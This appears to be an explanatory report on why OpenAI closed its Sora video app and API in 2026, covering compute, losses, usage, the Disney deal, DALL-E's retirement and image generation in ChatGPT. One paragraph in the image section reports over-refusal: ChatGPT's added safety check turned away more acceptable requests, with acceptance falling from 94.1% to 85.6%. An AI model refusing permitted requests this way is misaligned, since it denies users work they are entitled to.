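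At the same meeting, employees heard that Altman would hand oversight of safety and security to other executives so he could focus on raising capital and securing data centres and other computing resources, Axios reported, citing The Information. Chen took over safety, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over security. The company also said it had finished the initial development of its next major family of models, code-named Spud.

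These announcements suggest that OpenAI was short of chips and about to need more. Jin and Toonkel link the closure directly to Spud, writing that OpenAI had to free up computing resources for the coding and business products that would run on it. Spud was probably GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to developers on 24 April, two days before the Sora app went offline, although the company's release notes don't use the code name.

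### The Disney agreement

The closure also ended OpenAI's most prominent entertainment deal, a multi-year agreement with Disney. The companies had announced it in December 2025, when the code red had supposedly put Sora on hold. Altman had been working on the deal with Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, since before the Sora 2 launch, so it isn't surprising that they went ahead. But OpenAI was promising Disney more from Sora in the same month that Altman wanted his staff to spend less time on it.

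Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters from its own films and from Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, so people could put them into short Sora videos. In a joint press release, quoted at length in 404 Media's *Disney's Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Revolutionize Hollywood*, the companies promised that this would start in early 2026. A selection of the videos would stream on Disney+. Disney would also become a "major customer" of OpenAI, using its API to build new products and giving employees ChatGPT.

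Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and would not receive a cash fee for the use of its characters. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the deal as entirely in stock warrants, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a set price. Disney's reward would therefore have depended on OpenAI's shares rising in value.

Disney also had a strategic reason to sign. Jin and Toonkel write that the company saw the deal as proof that it could build a business licensing its characters for use in AI. By contrast, the day before the announcement, Disney sent Google, OpenAI's main rival, a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale" and demanding that it stop.

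The partnership seemed to be moving forward as late as February, when Iger said on an earnings call that short Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+, which was preparing a feed of vertical videos. The two companies were also discussing using ChatGPT throughout Disney, and the pilot of the enterprise version of Sora followed. But 404 Media notes that Disney dropped the project before the public could make anything with the characters.

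Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before OpenAI announced it on 24 March, and Jin and Toonkel describe them as shocked. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to warn them. The companies had never finalised the deal, even though both chief executives had promoted it in public.

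Traube also thought there might have been earlier signs of trouble, such as Disney's absence from OpenAI's most recent funding round. This is possible, but Traube was commenting as an outsider. Jin and Toonkel's reporting makes a gradual breakdown less likely, since Disney still expected to introduce Sora to some of its executives that spring.

A source familiar with the situation told Axios that no money ever changed hands. OpenAI therefore lost a promised investment, not money it had already received, which makes headlines about it "losing" Disney's billion dollars a little misleading. Accounts differ on who ended the partnership. 404 Media wrote that Disney was pulling out of the investment, while OpenAI told Bloomberg that the two companies were winding down the partnership together. In either case, OpenAI moved first by deciding to close Sora, which left little of the licensing deal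 because the deal had been about Sora videos.

The plan to give Disney's employees ChatGPT didn't depend on Sora and could in principle have gone ahead. By 29 March, however, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant". Disney had said publicly that it appreciated the "constructive collaboration" and would continue to work with AI platforms. The company, under its new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, was talking to more than a dozen other partners about AI tools.

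### How the app and the API ended

OpenAI shut the service down in stages.

| Service | Launch | Notice | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 1, United States | 9 December 2024 | By 27 February 2026 | 13 March 2026 |
| Sora app and website | 30 September 2025 (app) | 24 March 2026 | 26 April 2026 |
| Sora 2 in the API | 6 October 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

The app closed 33 days after the announcement and just under seven months after it opened. Developers had exactly six months' notice, the minimum that OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets for generally available models, so their extra time looks more like ordinary policy than a sign that OpenAI was reconsidering. Businesses that have built Sora into their own software need longer to adapt than people who make clips for fun.

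The notice period also meant that closing Sora didn't free all its chips at once. Closing the consumer app and website freed some in April, but OpenAI had to keep others available for developers' requests throughout the summer, after the new coding and business products had come out.

When OpenAI retires a model, it usually recommends a newer one, as it did when it directed developers who used DALL-E 3 to its GPT Image models. The notice for Sora lists no replacement for any of its six entries, which are the Videos API and five names or versions of the Sora 2 models. Developers who still wanted to generate video had to find another supplier. *Video generation with Sora*, a guide that OpenAI has kept online for reference, confirms that the company shut down the models and the Videos API on 24 September and that "no one-to-one replacement API is available".

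Users could save their videos before OpenAI deleted them, but the deadline was vague. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* tells users to request an export from a dedicated page and wait for an email saying the files are ready. Users could still do this in late August, four months after the app closed. OpenAI wrote that it might offer a final export window and would email users before the window opened. After that, it would permanently delete all data associated with their use of Sora.

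The company gave no date for the deletion. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* reported that OpenAI hadn't decided whether to offer the final window, so the safest course was to export everything immediately. The warning applied to images as well as videos, because people had used the Sora website to make both. The promise to delete "any data" presumably covers the face and voice recordings people had made for the app, though OpenAI doesn't mention these specifically. OpenAI could not recall clips that people had already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

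American users of Sora 1 had faced a stricter deadline. A notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, warned that all images and videos would be removed and advised people to download anything they wanted to keep before then. Users who learned of the deadline from the press had about two weeks to save their work. They could still make videos in Sora 2 until it closed six weeks later.

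OpenAI referred customers seeking refunds to its usual procedure for ChatGPT subscriptions. Customers with unused Sora credits could spend them on Codex, its coding tool, which helped programmers but was little use to people who had bought the credits to make films.

### Whether OpenAI still offers video

OpenAI's public product pages show no video generator for consumers or developers as of December 2026. OpenAI now states at the top of its original Sora 2 announcement that the product has been unavailable since 26 April, and directs readers to image creation in ChatGPT.

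The catalogue for developers has changed in the same way. OpenAI's *All models*, which includes the GPT-6.2 models released in mid-November, has headings for flagship models, for images, and for live conversation and audio. In late November, endoflife.date, an independent site that tracks when software loses support, did not list video among the kinds of model available through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's changelog for developers shows no video model added between the closure of the app and early November.

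The closest ChatGPT comes to video is the animated GIF, a short silent loop it has been able to make since OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. The GIFs come from the image models and are far more limited than Sora 2's clips, which had speech and sound effects. In October The Information published a report titled *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, but OpenAI has not brought the product back.

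## Why Sora was cut: chips, money, users and rivals

OpenAI said it closed Sora because it needed the chips for other work, and most of the evidence supports this. Sora also lost money, but too little to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. Its audience was shrinking and it had fallen behind rival models, which helps explain why executives chose Sora when they needed to free up chips.

### Why a clip takes so much computation

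A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token goes through the network once. A diffusion model for video processes every patch of the clip in every round of noise removal. The following example uses illustrative numbers because OpenAI has not published the real ones for Sora 2.

Take a 10-second clip at 24 frames a second, which makes 240 frames, each 1280 by 720 pixels. Suppose the compression network shrinks every frame to a grid of 160 by 90 positions and merges each group of four frames into one. Patches two positions wide then give 80 × 45, or 3,600, for each merged frame. There are 60 merged frames, so the whole clip has 216,000 patches. If the model cleans it up in 50 rounds, running once with the prompt and once without it each time, the work comes to

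216,000 patches × 50 rounds × 2 runs = 21.6 million patches processed

A 1,000-token text answer needs only 1,000 single-token passes, plus the computation to read the question. By this count, the clip takes about 21,600 times as much computation.

The real gap is much smaller because a large language model probably does more arithmetic per token than a video model does per patch, and chatbots often write long hidden reasoning before they answer. If the language model does 20 times as much arithmetic per token and writes 10,000 tokens, the ratio drops to 108. *Why Sora failed*, investor research from Sacra, puts the ratio at roughly 100.

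Longer clips are even harder to generate, because attention lets every patch draw on every other. With 216,000 patches, there are about 47 billion pairs in each layer of the network, on each run. Doubling the clip's length doubles the number of patches but quadruples the number of pairs. Engineers can leave out some pairs, but the video may lose the consistency that made Sora impressive.

Sacra estimates that a 10-second Sora clip took about 40 minutes of chip time and cost about $1.30. Users received their clips within a few minutes, so if the estimate is right, several chips must have worked on each clip at once. The cost works out to just under $2 per chip per hour, and Sacra appears to have calculated it from chip rental prices rather than taken it from OpenAI's accounts.

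Training is expensive for the same reason. Epoch AI counted Sora Turbo among the period's significant models, alongside GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3, when it estimated what OpenAI had spent on final training runs.

### How many people used Sora

Axios noted that the Sora app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, even though people needed an invitation. The most widely repeated figures for the app's later decline come from Similarweb, which estimates website and app use. Jin and Toonkel cite Similarweb data showing that worldwide users peaked at roughly a million soon after launch and fell to fewer than 500,000 in the following months.

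They don't say whether these are daily or monthly users, but the figures are almost certainly daily. Mordi, writing for a small AI news site while the app was still new, described the same Similarweb data as daily active users on iPhones and Android phones. The number reached about a million in early November 2025, then fell to around 750,000, where it stayed until early December. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also calls the peak a daily figure.

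Sora's monthly audience was much larger. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives an average of 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026, from Sensor Tower, another company that tracks apps. If both companies' figures are about right, only around one in ten of the people who used Sora in a month opened it on a given day. Many people apparently used it only occasionally, a poor result for a social app that depended on people coming back to see what their friends had made.

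Downloads also fell sharply, though estimates of the drop differ. Appfigures, a third tracking company, estimated 3,332,200 downloads in November and 1,128,700 in February, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. That is a fall of 66%. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports figures obtained from Sensor Tower that start higher and fall further.

| Month | Appfigures estimate | Sensor Tower estimate |
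|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.7 million (iPhone only) | 4.8 million |
| November 2025 | 3.3 million | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |

Interest among iPhone owners was already falling by November, though that month looks like the high point in both columns. Sherwood News reports Appfigures estimates of nearly 2.7 million iPhone downloads by the end of October, 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. The Android version came out in early November and hid the decline by adding 1.4 million downloads that month. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower told Field that the most notable thing was that downloads dropped while OpenAI was opening the app to new countries, which alone should have produced some growth.

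The evidence that Sora failed to keep its audience is good, because daily use fell along with downloads. Downloads alone can fall while people keep using an app, since existing users don't need to download it again. However, all of the evidence comes from outside estimates, and OpenAI never published its own numbers.

### What it lost and what it earned

Jin and Toonkel report that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day, citing one person familiar with the matter. They don't say which months the figure covers, or whether it includes research and training as well as making clips for users.

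The app launched on 30 September 2025, 175 days before the announcement on 24 March 2026. At a steady $1 million a day, the loss over that period would total about $175 million. The daily loss probably varied, because the cost of making clips would have depended on how many people were making them.

Sacra gives a far higher figure of $15 million a day, or $5.4 billion a year. This is spending on video generation rather than a loss, but Sora earned far too little for that to explain the difference. The method is a bigger concern because, at $1.30 a clip, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. Even at the app's peak of a million daily users, each would have had to make 11 or 12 a day, and the app allowed about five free ones by the time OpenAI announced the closure. Developers and people using the website made clips too, but probably not enough to make up the gap.

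At the same cost per clip, the smaller figure looks reasonable. A million dollars pays for about 770,000 clips, or about 0.8 per daily user when the app had a million users and about 1.5 when it had 500,000. This doesn't confirm what the Journal's source said, since the $1.30 is itself an estimate, but it suggests that $15 million describes a very busy day at best and that a sustained loss was much closer to $1 million.

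The app brought in very little money. Appfigures estimated lifetime in-app purchases at about $2.1 million. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* reported that December was the best month, at $540,000. By the end of January, people had downloaded the app nearly 10 million times and spent $1.4 million in it, or about 14 cents per download.

Most of Sora's revenue came from ChatGPT subscribers rather than in-app purchases, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. Subscribers paid $20 or $200 a month, which included longer or sharper videos. Developers also paid for the API. It is hard to say how much subscription revenue to attribute to Sora, since many subscribers would have paid anyway, and it is unclear whether the Journal's source counted any of it.

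Sora's loss of $1 million a day was a small part of OpenAI's budget, though it would be reason enough for most companies to close a product. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relays the Financial Times' figures for OpenAI's total spending, taken from audited accounts. TechSpot gives more exact numbers for two of the main categories. The last row of the table uses the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spending on compute in 2026.

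| OpenAI's spending | Average per day | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, 2025 ($34 billion) | $93 million | 1.1% |
| Research and development, 2025 ($19.18 billion) | $53 million | 1.9% |
| Cost of revenue, 2025 ($7.5 billion) | $21 million | 4.9% |
| Compute, 2026 (about $50 billion) | $137 million | 0.7% |

Sora looks worst in the third row, which compares its losses with OpenAI's cost of revenue. This is what the company spends on delivering its products, and much of it goes on running models for users. Sora's losses equaled about 5% of that spending, yet it had fewer than a million daily users, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Even so, OpenAI could easily have afforded to continue. Field reports that the company raised another $10 billion from investors on the day it announced the closure. That would have covered Sora's losses, at $1 million a day, for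 27 years.

### What else OpenAI needed the chips for

A company with plenty of money may still be unable to get more chips quickly. OpenAI had already run into this problem. The cost of running its models quadrupled in 2025, and The Decoder reports that the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice when demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded its expectations. CGTN (2026), citing Reuters and The Information, reported that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its services, fell from 40% to 33%.

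In these circumstances, the main drawback of Sora was that it used chips OpenAI could have put to other work. At Sacra's implied price of just under $2 per chip per hour, $1 million a day pays for about 21,000 chips running day and night. This is a rough upper estimate of the chips behind the reported loss, because some of that money may have gone to staff and other expenses. But that many chips would have been useful to any team trying to release a new product.

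The new product was Spud, the next major model. Heath (2026), who writes a newsletter about technology companies, reports that Altman told staff on 24 March that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and expected a "very strong model" within a few weeks. Altman also said the team believed it could "really accelerate the economy". OpenAI needed Sora's chips for the remaining work on Spud and, above all, to run the coding and business products built on it. Jin and Toonkel give the same explanation. OpenAI probably didn't need the chips for pretraining, the largest stage of training, because that was already over.

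DeepLearning.AI reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing resources to Spud before it announced the closure. Much of its account comes from the Journal, where Jin and Toonkel write only that OpenAI needed to free up resources. The app was still making clips on 24 March, so OpenAI can't have moved all of Sora's resources by then.

OpenAI had much stronger reasons to use its chips for coding and business products than for video. Anthropic was ahead in that market, and Jin and Toonkel write that its advances that winter stirred fears that AI could replace traditional software, briefly setting off a fall in the stock market. OpenAI wanted its revenue from business customers to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder. Coding tools for companies could contribute to that target in a way that consumer video mostly couldn't.

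Altman gave the same explanation in his first interview after the closure, on the podcast Mostly Human. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating* quotes him as saying, "It's always about compute." He compared the decision to one OpenAI made around the time of GPT-3, an early language model, when it stopped several projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate on language models. He said that three or six months earlier he had not expected to be in this position.

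Altman's explanation fits what OpenAI did, although he had good reason to prefer it, since a promising new model is more pleasant to talk about than an app people have stopped using. OpenAI's promises to Disney in December would have been odd if executives had already been planning to give up on video. The explanation also fits the accounts of people outside management, including Heath, whose summary was that "the GPUs are better used elsewhere" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models).

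Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, draws a lesson from this for other AI companies. A product like Sora fails if few people use it, and the company runs out of chips if a great many do. More users would have helped OpenAI financially only if they had paid more than their clips cost, and few people using the app paid anything. Sora's falling audience may even have reduced its losses, but it also removed the main argument for accepting them, that the app might become the next ChatGPT.

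### The planned share offering

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Jin and Toonkel write that it was tightening its spending before the offering, which led executives to look more critically at Sora. The sale seemed close at the time, as TheWrap, citing the Journal, said OpenAI could consider it as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. In February the company had set a target of about $600 billion in total compute spending through 2030, according to CGTN. Altman had spoken the year before of a $1.4 trillion commitment, though the two figures may not cover the same years.

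Closing Sora would barely have changed the accounts that investors would see. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion, so saving $1 million a day would have closed less than 2% of the $21 billion gap. Investors might have cared more about the impression that OpenAI was taking on too much, and closing a famous product is a visible way to respond. The share offering is therefore a believable reason for the general tightening, but a weak explanation for closing Sora in particular.

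A prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business to potential shareholders, might eventually show what Sora cost, but OpenAI had not published one by the beginning of December 2026. It filed a draft confidentially, which allows a company to start the process without immediately making its detailed finances public (Fox Business, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Altman said in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). If OpenAI closed Sora in March partly to tidy up for investors, it acted at least nine months earlier than it needed to.

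### Whether Sora had too many chips or too few

The Financial Times' sources said in February that the Sora team felt under-resourced. Jin and Toonkel reported in March that some OpenAI researchers, who could see how the company divided its chips, were surprised by how much Sora received. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, also found that employees had complained that Sora was a drag on the company's computing resources. These accounts seem to conflict, but they could all be accurate.

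The simplest explanation is that the two accounts describe different times. In their story, Jin and Toonkel mention the surprised researchers between Meta's offers of spring 2025 and the app's launch that September. That order doesn't prove when the researchers were surprised, but it makes sense, because the team was training and preparing Sora 2 over those months, when a video group would need the most chips. The Financial Times' sources were talking in February 2026, after the code red had put Sora on hold for eight weeks. By then the team may also have known that its next training run was in doubt.

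Another possibility is that most of Sora's chips were making clips for users, which left few for research. Suppose, for illustration, that the Sora group had 30,000 chips and the app and API needed 21,000 of them. The researchers would have had 9,000, and fewer whenever the app was busier. The Journal doesn't say whether the internal dashboard counted chips that served users as part of a team's share. If it did, the app's launch would have made Sora's share look larger to colleagues even though its researchers had fewer chips to use.

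The two groups also judged Sora's share of the chips by different standards. Critics compared it with what video earned and what it did for the language models. Since both were close to nothing, almost any share would have looked too large. Sora's researchers would more naturally have compared it with what their next model needed and what Google was spending. A team that gets 60% of the chips it needs for a large training run may have to settle for a smaller model, so it can reasonably feel under-resourced even if it has more chips than most other teams.

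The difference in timing is probably the most important of these, because it has the best support and doesn't depend on how the dashboard worked. Users' requests grew after launch, which would have made the change feel worse. The team had enough to train and launch Sora 2 in 2025, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that OpenAI had kept Sora short of resources all along.

Palazzolo and Efrati's wording also suggests that colleagues objected mainly to the app. If so, the researchers who wanted to simulate the physical world may have been blamed for chips that the app was using to make joke videos for its users.

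### Copyright, deepfakes and the brand

Sora caused OpenAI problems besides its costs. Its copyright protections were loose at first, and people quickly began making videos with Pikachu and other famous characters. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, objected, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and performers such as Bryan Cranston. OpenAI responded by giving rights holders more control and offering them a way to earn money from the app.

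Deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, were a separate problem. Users of the app often made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., including some in which he announced dreams about video games and Sora's content rules. OpenAI removed his likeness after his estate complained. Altman had volunteered his own face, and Jin and Toonkel write that he didn't seem to mind the resulting videos, some of which were violent or disturbing.

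When OpenAI previewed the Sora app internally in late September 2025, some employees worried about the safety of letting people make realistic videos, and others thought an app designed to hold people's attention would hurt the company's brand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* says the concern about the brand grew after launch, as the app filled with low-quality videos.

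These problems don't explain the timing well. OpenAI knew about the risks when it released the app. By March 2026 the copyright dispute had arguably become less dangerous, because Disney, one of the world's most powerful owners of characters, had agreed to license them. The day before the closure, OpenAI published a post about strengthening Sora's protections, including stricter ones for videos of children and teenagers, so some staff evidently still expected the product to have a future.

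The way OpenAI closed Sora also suggests that concern about harm was not the reason. If its lawyers or safety staff had considered the model too dangerous, they probably would not have let developers use it for another six months. The company also kept image generation in ChatGPT, even though it raises many of the same questions about copyrighted characters and fake pictures of real people.

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, was angry about this. He told Field that he didn't regret losing a tool for making "AI slop", but that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of real harm. In his view, six months of Sora had got people used to doubting whatever they saw, including footage of wars, and the effects would outlast the app. His reading of OpenAI's motives fits the evidence, though he is an outsider.

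Altman has offered one explanation that isn't about chips. *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI closed the app to avoid adding the addictive features that would have made it commercially viable. He may well be sincere, since a free video app usually makes money by keeping people watching. But this only explains why OpenAI closed the social app. It could have dropped the feed and kept selling video to developers and film studios, who don't need addictive features. According to Çelebi, Altman also confirmed that the company had rejected an internal proposal to put Sora's features into ChatGPT.

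The trouble over copyright and deepfakes most likely made Sora easier to give up. Executives who had to choose between products would have found it harder to defend one that actors and studios disliked, that embarrassed some of the staff and that fewer people used each month.

### Whether rivals had beaten it

Sora 2 was one of the best video models in the world when it came out, but by spring 2026 the more expensive version, Sora 2 Pro, was 19th in a public ranking of video models by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Several companies had more than one model in the ranking, so OpenAI probably placed higher than 19th among companies. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Sora 2 Pro was well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

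Trevor Harries-Jones is on the board of the Render Network Foundation, a non-profit that lets people compare AI video models. He told Field that Sora wasn't winning in any particular use, and that customers can switch between models very easily. If that is right, a company gains little from being almost as good as its rivals.

OpenAI's choices were partly a cause of Sora's fall in the ranking, as well as a response to it. Sora 2 was nearly six months old at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI had cancelled the training run for its successor. To catch up, OpenAI would have had to pay for that run and probably for others after it, since rivals were improving quickly. Competition therefore made the chip shortage worse, because OpenAI needed chips both to run the current model and to train better ones every few months.

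Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou, the Chinese company that owns Kling, continued to develop their video models. Bloomberg reports that Kling already had more monthly users than Sora in March, an average of 7.8 million compared with 4.7 million. Kling's weekly users rose a modest 4% to 2.6 million in the week after OpenAI's announcement, but Sora was still open then and its users had no urgent reason to leave.

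Sacra argues that Sora's strongest competitors had an advantage OpenAI couldn't easily match, because they owned large video platforms. Google has YouTube, ByteDance has TikTok, and Kuaishou has its own video app. These platforms supply training clips, information about what people like to watch, and an audience for the results. OpenAI had to get data through deals with companies such as Shutterstock and tried to build an audience from nothing. People who made something good in Sora often posted it on TikTok or Instagram, where far more people would see it.

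The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because a platform is not enough to protect a video team. Elon Musk's companies own the social network X, and his AI group's video model ranked well above Sora 2 Pro in the spring of 2026. But in November the group, now part of SpaceX, laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making images and video. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* describes them as most of the team.

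TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese-language news brief about layoffs on SpaceX's Grok Imagine video team, says the company was moving resources to AI coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. It kept a few employees to maintain Grok Imagine, which remained open to users. OpenAI, by contrast, had closed Sora in March and said it would keep the researchers. But both companies were taking resources from video to try to catch up in coding and agents.

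## DALL-E's retirement and the growth of image generation inside ChatGPT

OpenAI switched off the last DALL-E models on 12 May 2026, 16 days after it closed the Sora app. It had announced the DALL-E shutdown the previous November, before the code red and the Financial Times story, so the shutdown doesn't appear to have been part of the same retreat. By then OpenAI had already replaced DALL-E with newer image models, and it released three more versions of those models after the story appeared.

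### The November 2025 notice

OpenAI told developers on 14 November 2025 that it would remove DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 from the API in May 2026. Altman declared the code red on 1 December, and the newspaper's story came out on 3 February, so neither the code red nor anything OpenAI decided in 2026 can have caused the withdrawal. The May shutdown came at the end of a 179-day notice period, almost exactly OpenAI's usual six months.

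OpenAI gave no reason in the notice, but the quality and price of its newer models suggest one. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks image models by asking people to choose between pictures without knowing which model made which. It turns the votes into Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their comparisons:

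1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In September 2026, DALL-E 3 had a score of 776 and GPT Image 1, which OpenAI had released to developers in April 2025, had 1010, so people would prefer GPT Image 1's pictures to DALL-E 3's about 79% of the time. But GPT Image 1 cost $167 per 1,000 images, compared with $40 for DALL-E 3, so some developers still had a reason to use the older model.

That reason disappeared in October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT Image 1 Mini. At its medium setting, Mini cost $11 per 1,000 images and would beat DALL-E 3 about 69% of the time. The notice followed a month later. The link between the two events is only an inference, but DALL-E 3 was by then both worse and more expensive than its replacement, which would have been reason enough to withdraw it without a new strategy.

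Some versions of the complaint still fit the dates. One of the newspaper's sources said the company had been winding down projects unrelated to language models over the previous year, and moving image generation into GPT-4o in March 2025 was a choice in favour of language models. Someone who had spent years on diffusion models might well have seen it as a loss. But OpenAI made that choice almost a year before the story, and it led to a much better image generator.

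### What changed in March 2025

Before March 2025, ChatGPT generated text and images with separate models. When a user asked for a picture, the language model wrote a prompt and passed it to DALL-E 3, which made the image by diffusion. Any detail the language model left out of the prompt, such as one from earlier in the conversation, never reached DALL-E 3.

The new generator was part of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety report published at the launch, describes it as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT". An autoregressive model produces its output one token at a time, as a language model does when it writes. In mathematical terms, it splits the probability of a whole sequence of tokens, x_1 to x_n, into a chain of smaller predictions:

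p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1))

The same network can also generate images if some of the tokens represent parts of pictures. The earlier tokens can then include the conversation, any photographs the user has uploaded and the finished part of the picture. Gabriel Goh, who led the work, told The Verge that the system generates an image from left to right and top to bottom, much as people write.

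This was partly a return to the method of the first DALL-E, but GPT-4o was also a capable language model. OpenAI says it trained its models on the "joint distribution of online images and text", so they learned how images relate to words and to one another.

OpenAI hinted at a further step in a sample image of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. The text on the board, specified in the prompt OpenAI published with the image, is a proposal to model text, pixels and sound with "one big autoregressive transformer". It lists two drawbacks, "varying bit-rate across modalities" and "compute not adaptive".

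Both drawbacks arise because pictures contain far more raw data than text. A square image 1,024 pixels wide has more than a million pixels, many nearly identical to their neighbours. A model that predicted them one at a time would use as much computation on a patch of blue sky as on a face.

The whiteboard also lists two fixes. The transformer can work with a compressed version of the picture, and a "powerful decoder" can then fill in the detail. A diagram in the corner shows tokens passing through a transformer and then diffusion to become pixels. If GPT-4o worked like this, OpenAI had kept diffusion, but only as the last stage of a process that the language model controlled.

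But the whiteboard was a prompt for a demonstration, and OpenAI never confirmed that it describes the real system. The whiteboard is still more informative than the safety report, which doesn't mention a diffusion stage.

### What the new method improved

The most obvious improvement was in text. DALL-E 3 often misspelled words in its pictures, a common weakness of diffusion models. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, an AI company founder quoted in TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, explained that writing covers only a tiny part of most images, so a diffusion model mainly learns the patterns that cover more of the pixels. Goh speculated that drawing in sequence helped with both text and "binding", which means giving each object the right colour and shape. He also said that good text had taken "many months of small improvements", so the change of method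 was probably not the only cause.

The generator also followed longer instructions. OpenAI said it could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. As a demonstration, the company published a grid of 16 objects, including a blue star, a polka-dot bow tie and a giraffe.

The third improvement was editing over several turns. In one example, a user uploaded a photo of a cat, gave the cat a detective's hat and a monocle, and then turned it into a character in a video game with menus and a quest list. The cat stayed recognisable because the model could refer back to the earlier pictures.

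OpenAI labelled the 16-object grid "best of 5" and several other samples "best of 8", meaning it had picked the best of that many attempts. People using ChatGPT would have seen more failures. The Artificial Analysis votes are better evidence because people there judge ordinary results. Those voters also rated GPT Image 1 far above DALL-E 3.

The safety report includes some measurements of both models, mostly of bias. When OpenAI used prompts like "a doctor", which don't specify race, 90% of the people DALL-E 3 drew appeared to be white, compared with 67% for the new generator. OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times, and the share of prompts that produced people of more than one race rose from 52% with DALL-E 3 to 85% with the new generator.

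Using the language model to control image generation also had drawbacks. Images often took up to a minute to appear. ChatGPT's safety training became the first check on a request, and it sometimes made the chatbot too cautious. In tests based on attacks by outside experts, adding ChatGPT's refusals to the other filters raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of acceptable requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%.

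According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, the greatest benefit of the new arrangement was control. A company that generates images with its main model can train that model to follow the same rules in pictures and conversation, and no longer has to steer a second model by rewriting prompts. This helps explain why OpenAI would prefer one model to two even if the pictures were equally good.

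### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI hasn't published the size of any GPT Image model, the computing power used to train it, or a full account of its design. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the training data only in general terms, as a mix of public information from the internet, material from partners, and data that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated.

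It is also unclear whether the newer image models are still part of a language model. At a press briefing in April 2026, OpenAI declined to tell TechCrunch what kind of model powered ChatGPT Images 2.0. The company now numbers its image models separately from its language models and releases them on different dates, which suggests that it trains them separately to some extent. The September system card also describes ChatGPT checking a request before sending it to "the image generation model", as if this were a different model.

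That wording doesn't settle the question, because the 2025 safety report also called the GPT-4o generator a tool that the chat model could trigger, even though it described the generator as part of GPT-4o.

However, OpenAI's image models probably still have a good deal in common with language models, judging by one of the company's safety tests. To test Images 2.5 for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking, OpenAI gave it questions designed for language models, told it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and answer, and graded the answer in the picture. This test would make little sense for a model that couldn't reason in words. Neither version of the model reached OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI has not made public how much its image models share with language models.

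### From GPT Image 1 to Images 2.6

OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 on 16 December 2025, during the code red. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese version of the announcement, says that the model made images up to four times faster and could change one part of a photograph without altering the lighting, the composition or a person's appearance. OpenAI also gave images their own section in ChatGPT, with ready-made ideas to try.

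OpenAI announced the next release, ChatGPT Images 2.0, on 21 April 2026. It was a bigger change, as the model could plan a picture before drawing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model could also search the web for context, make up to eight matching images from one prompt and write accurately in non-Latin scripts. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0, Codex Labs developer training service* (2026), images could be up to 2,000 pixels wide and up to three times as wide as they were tall, which suits infographics.

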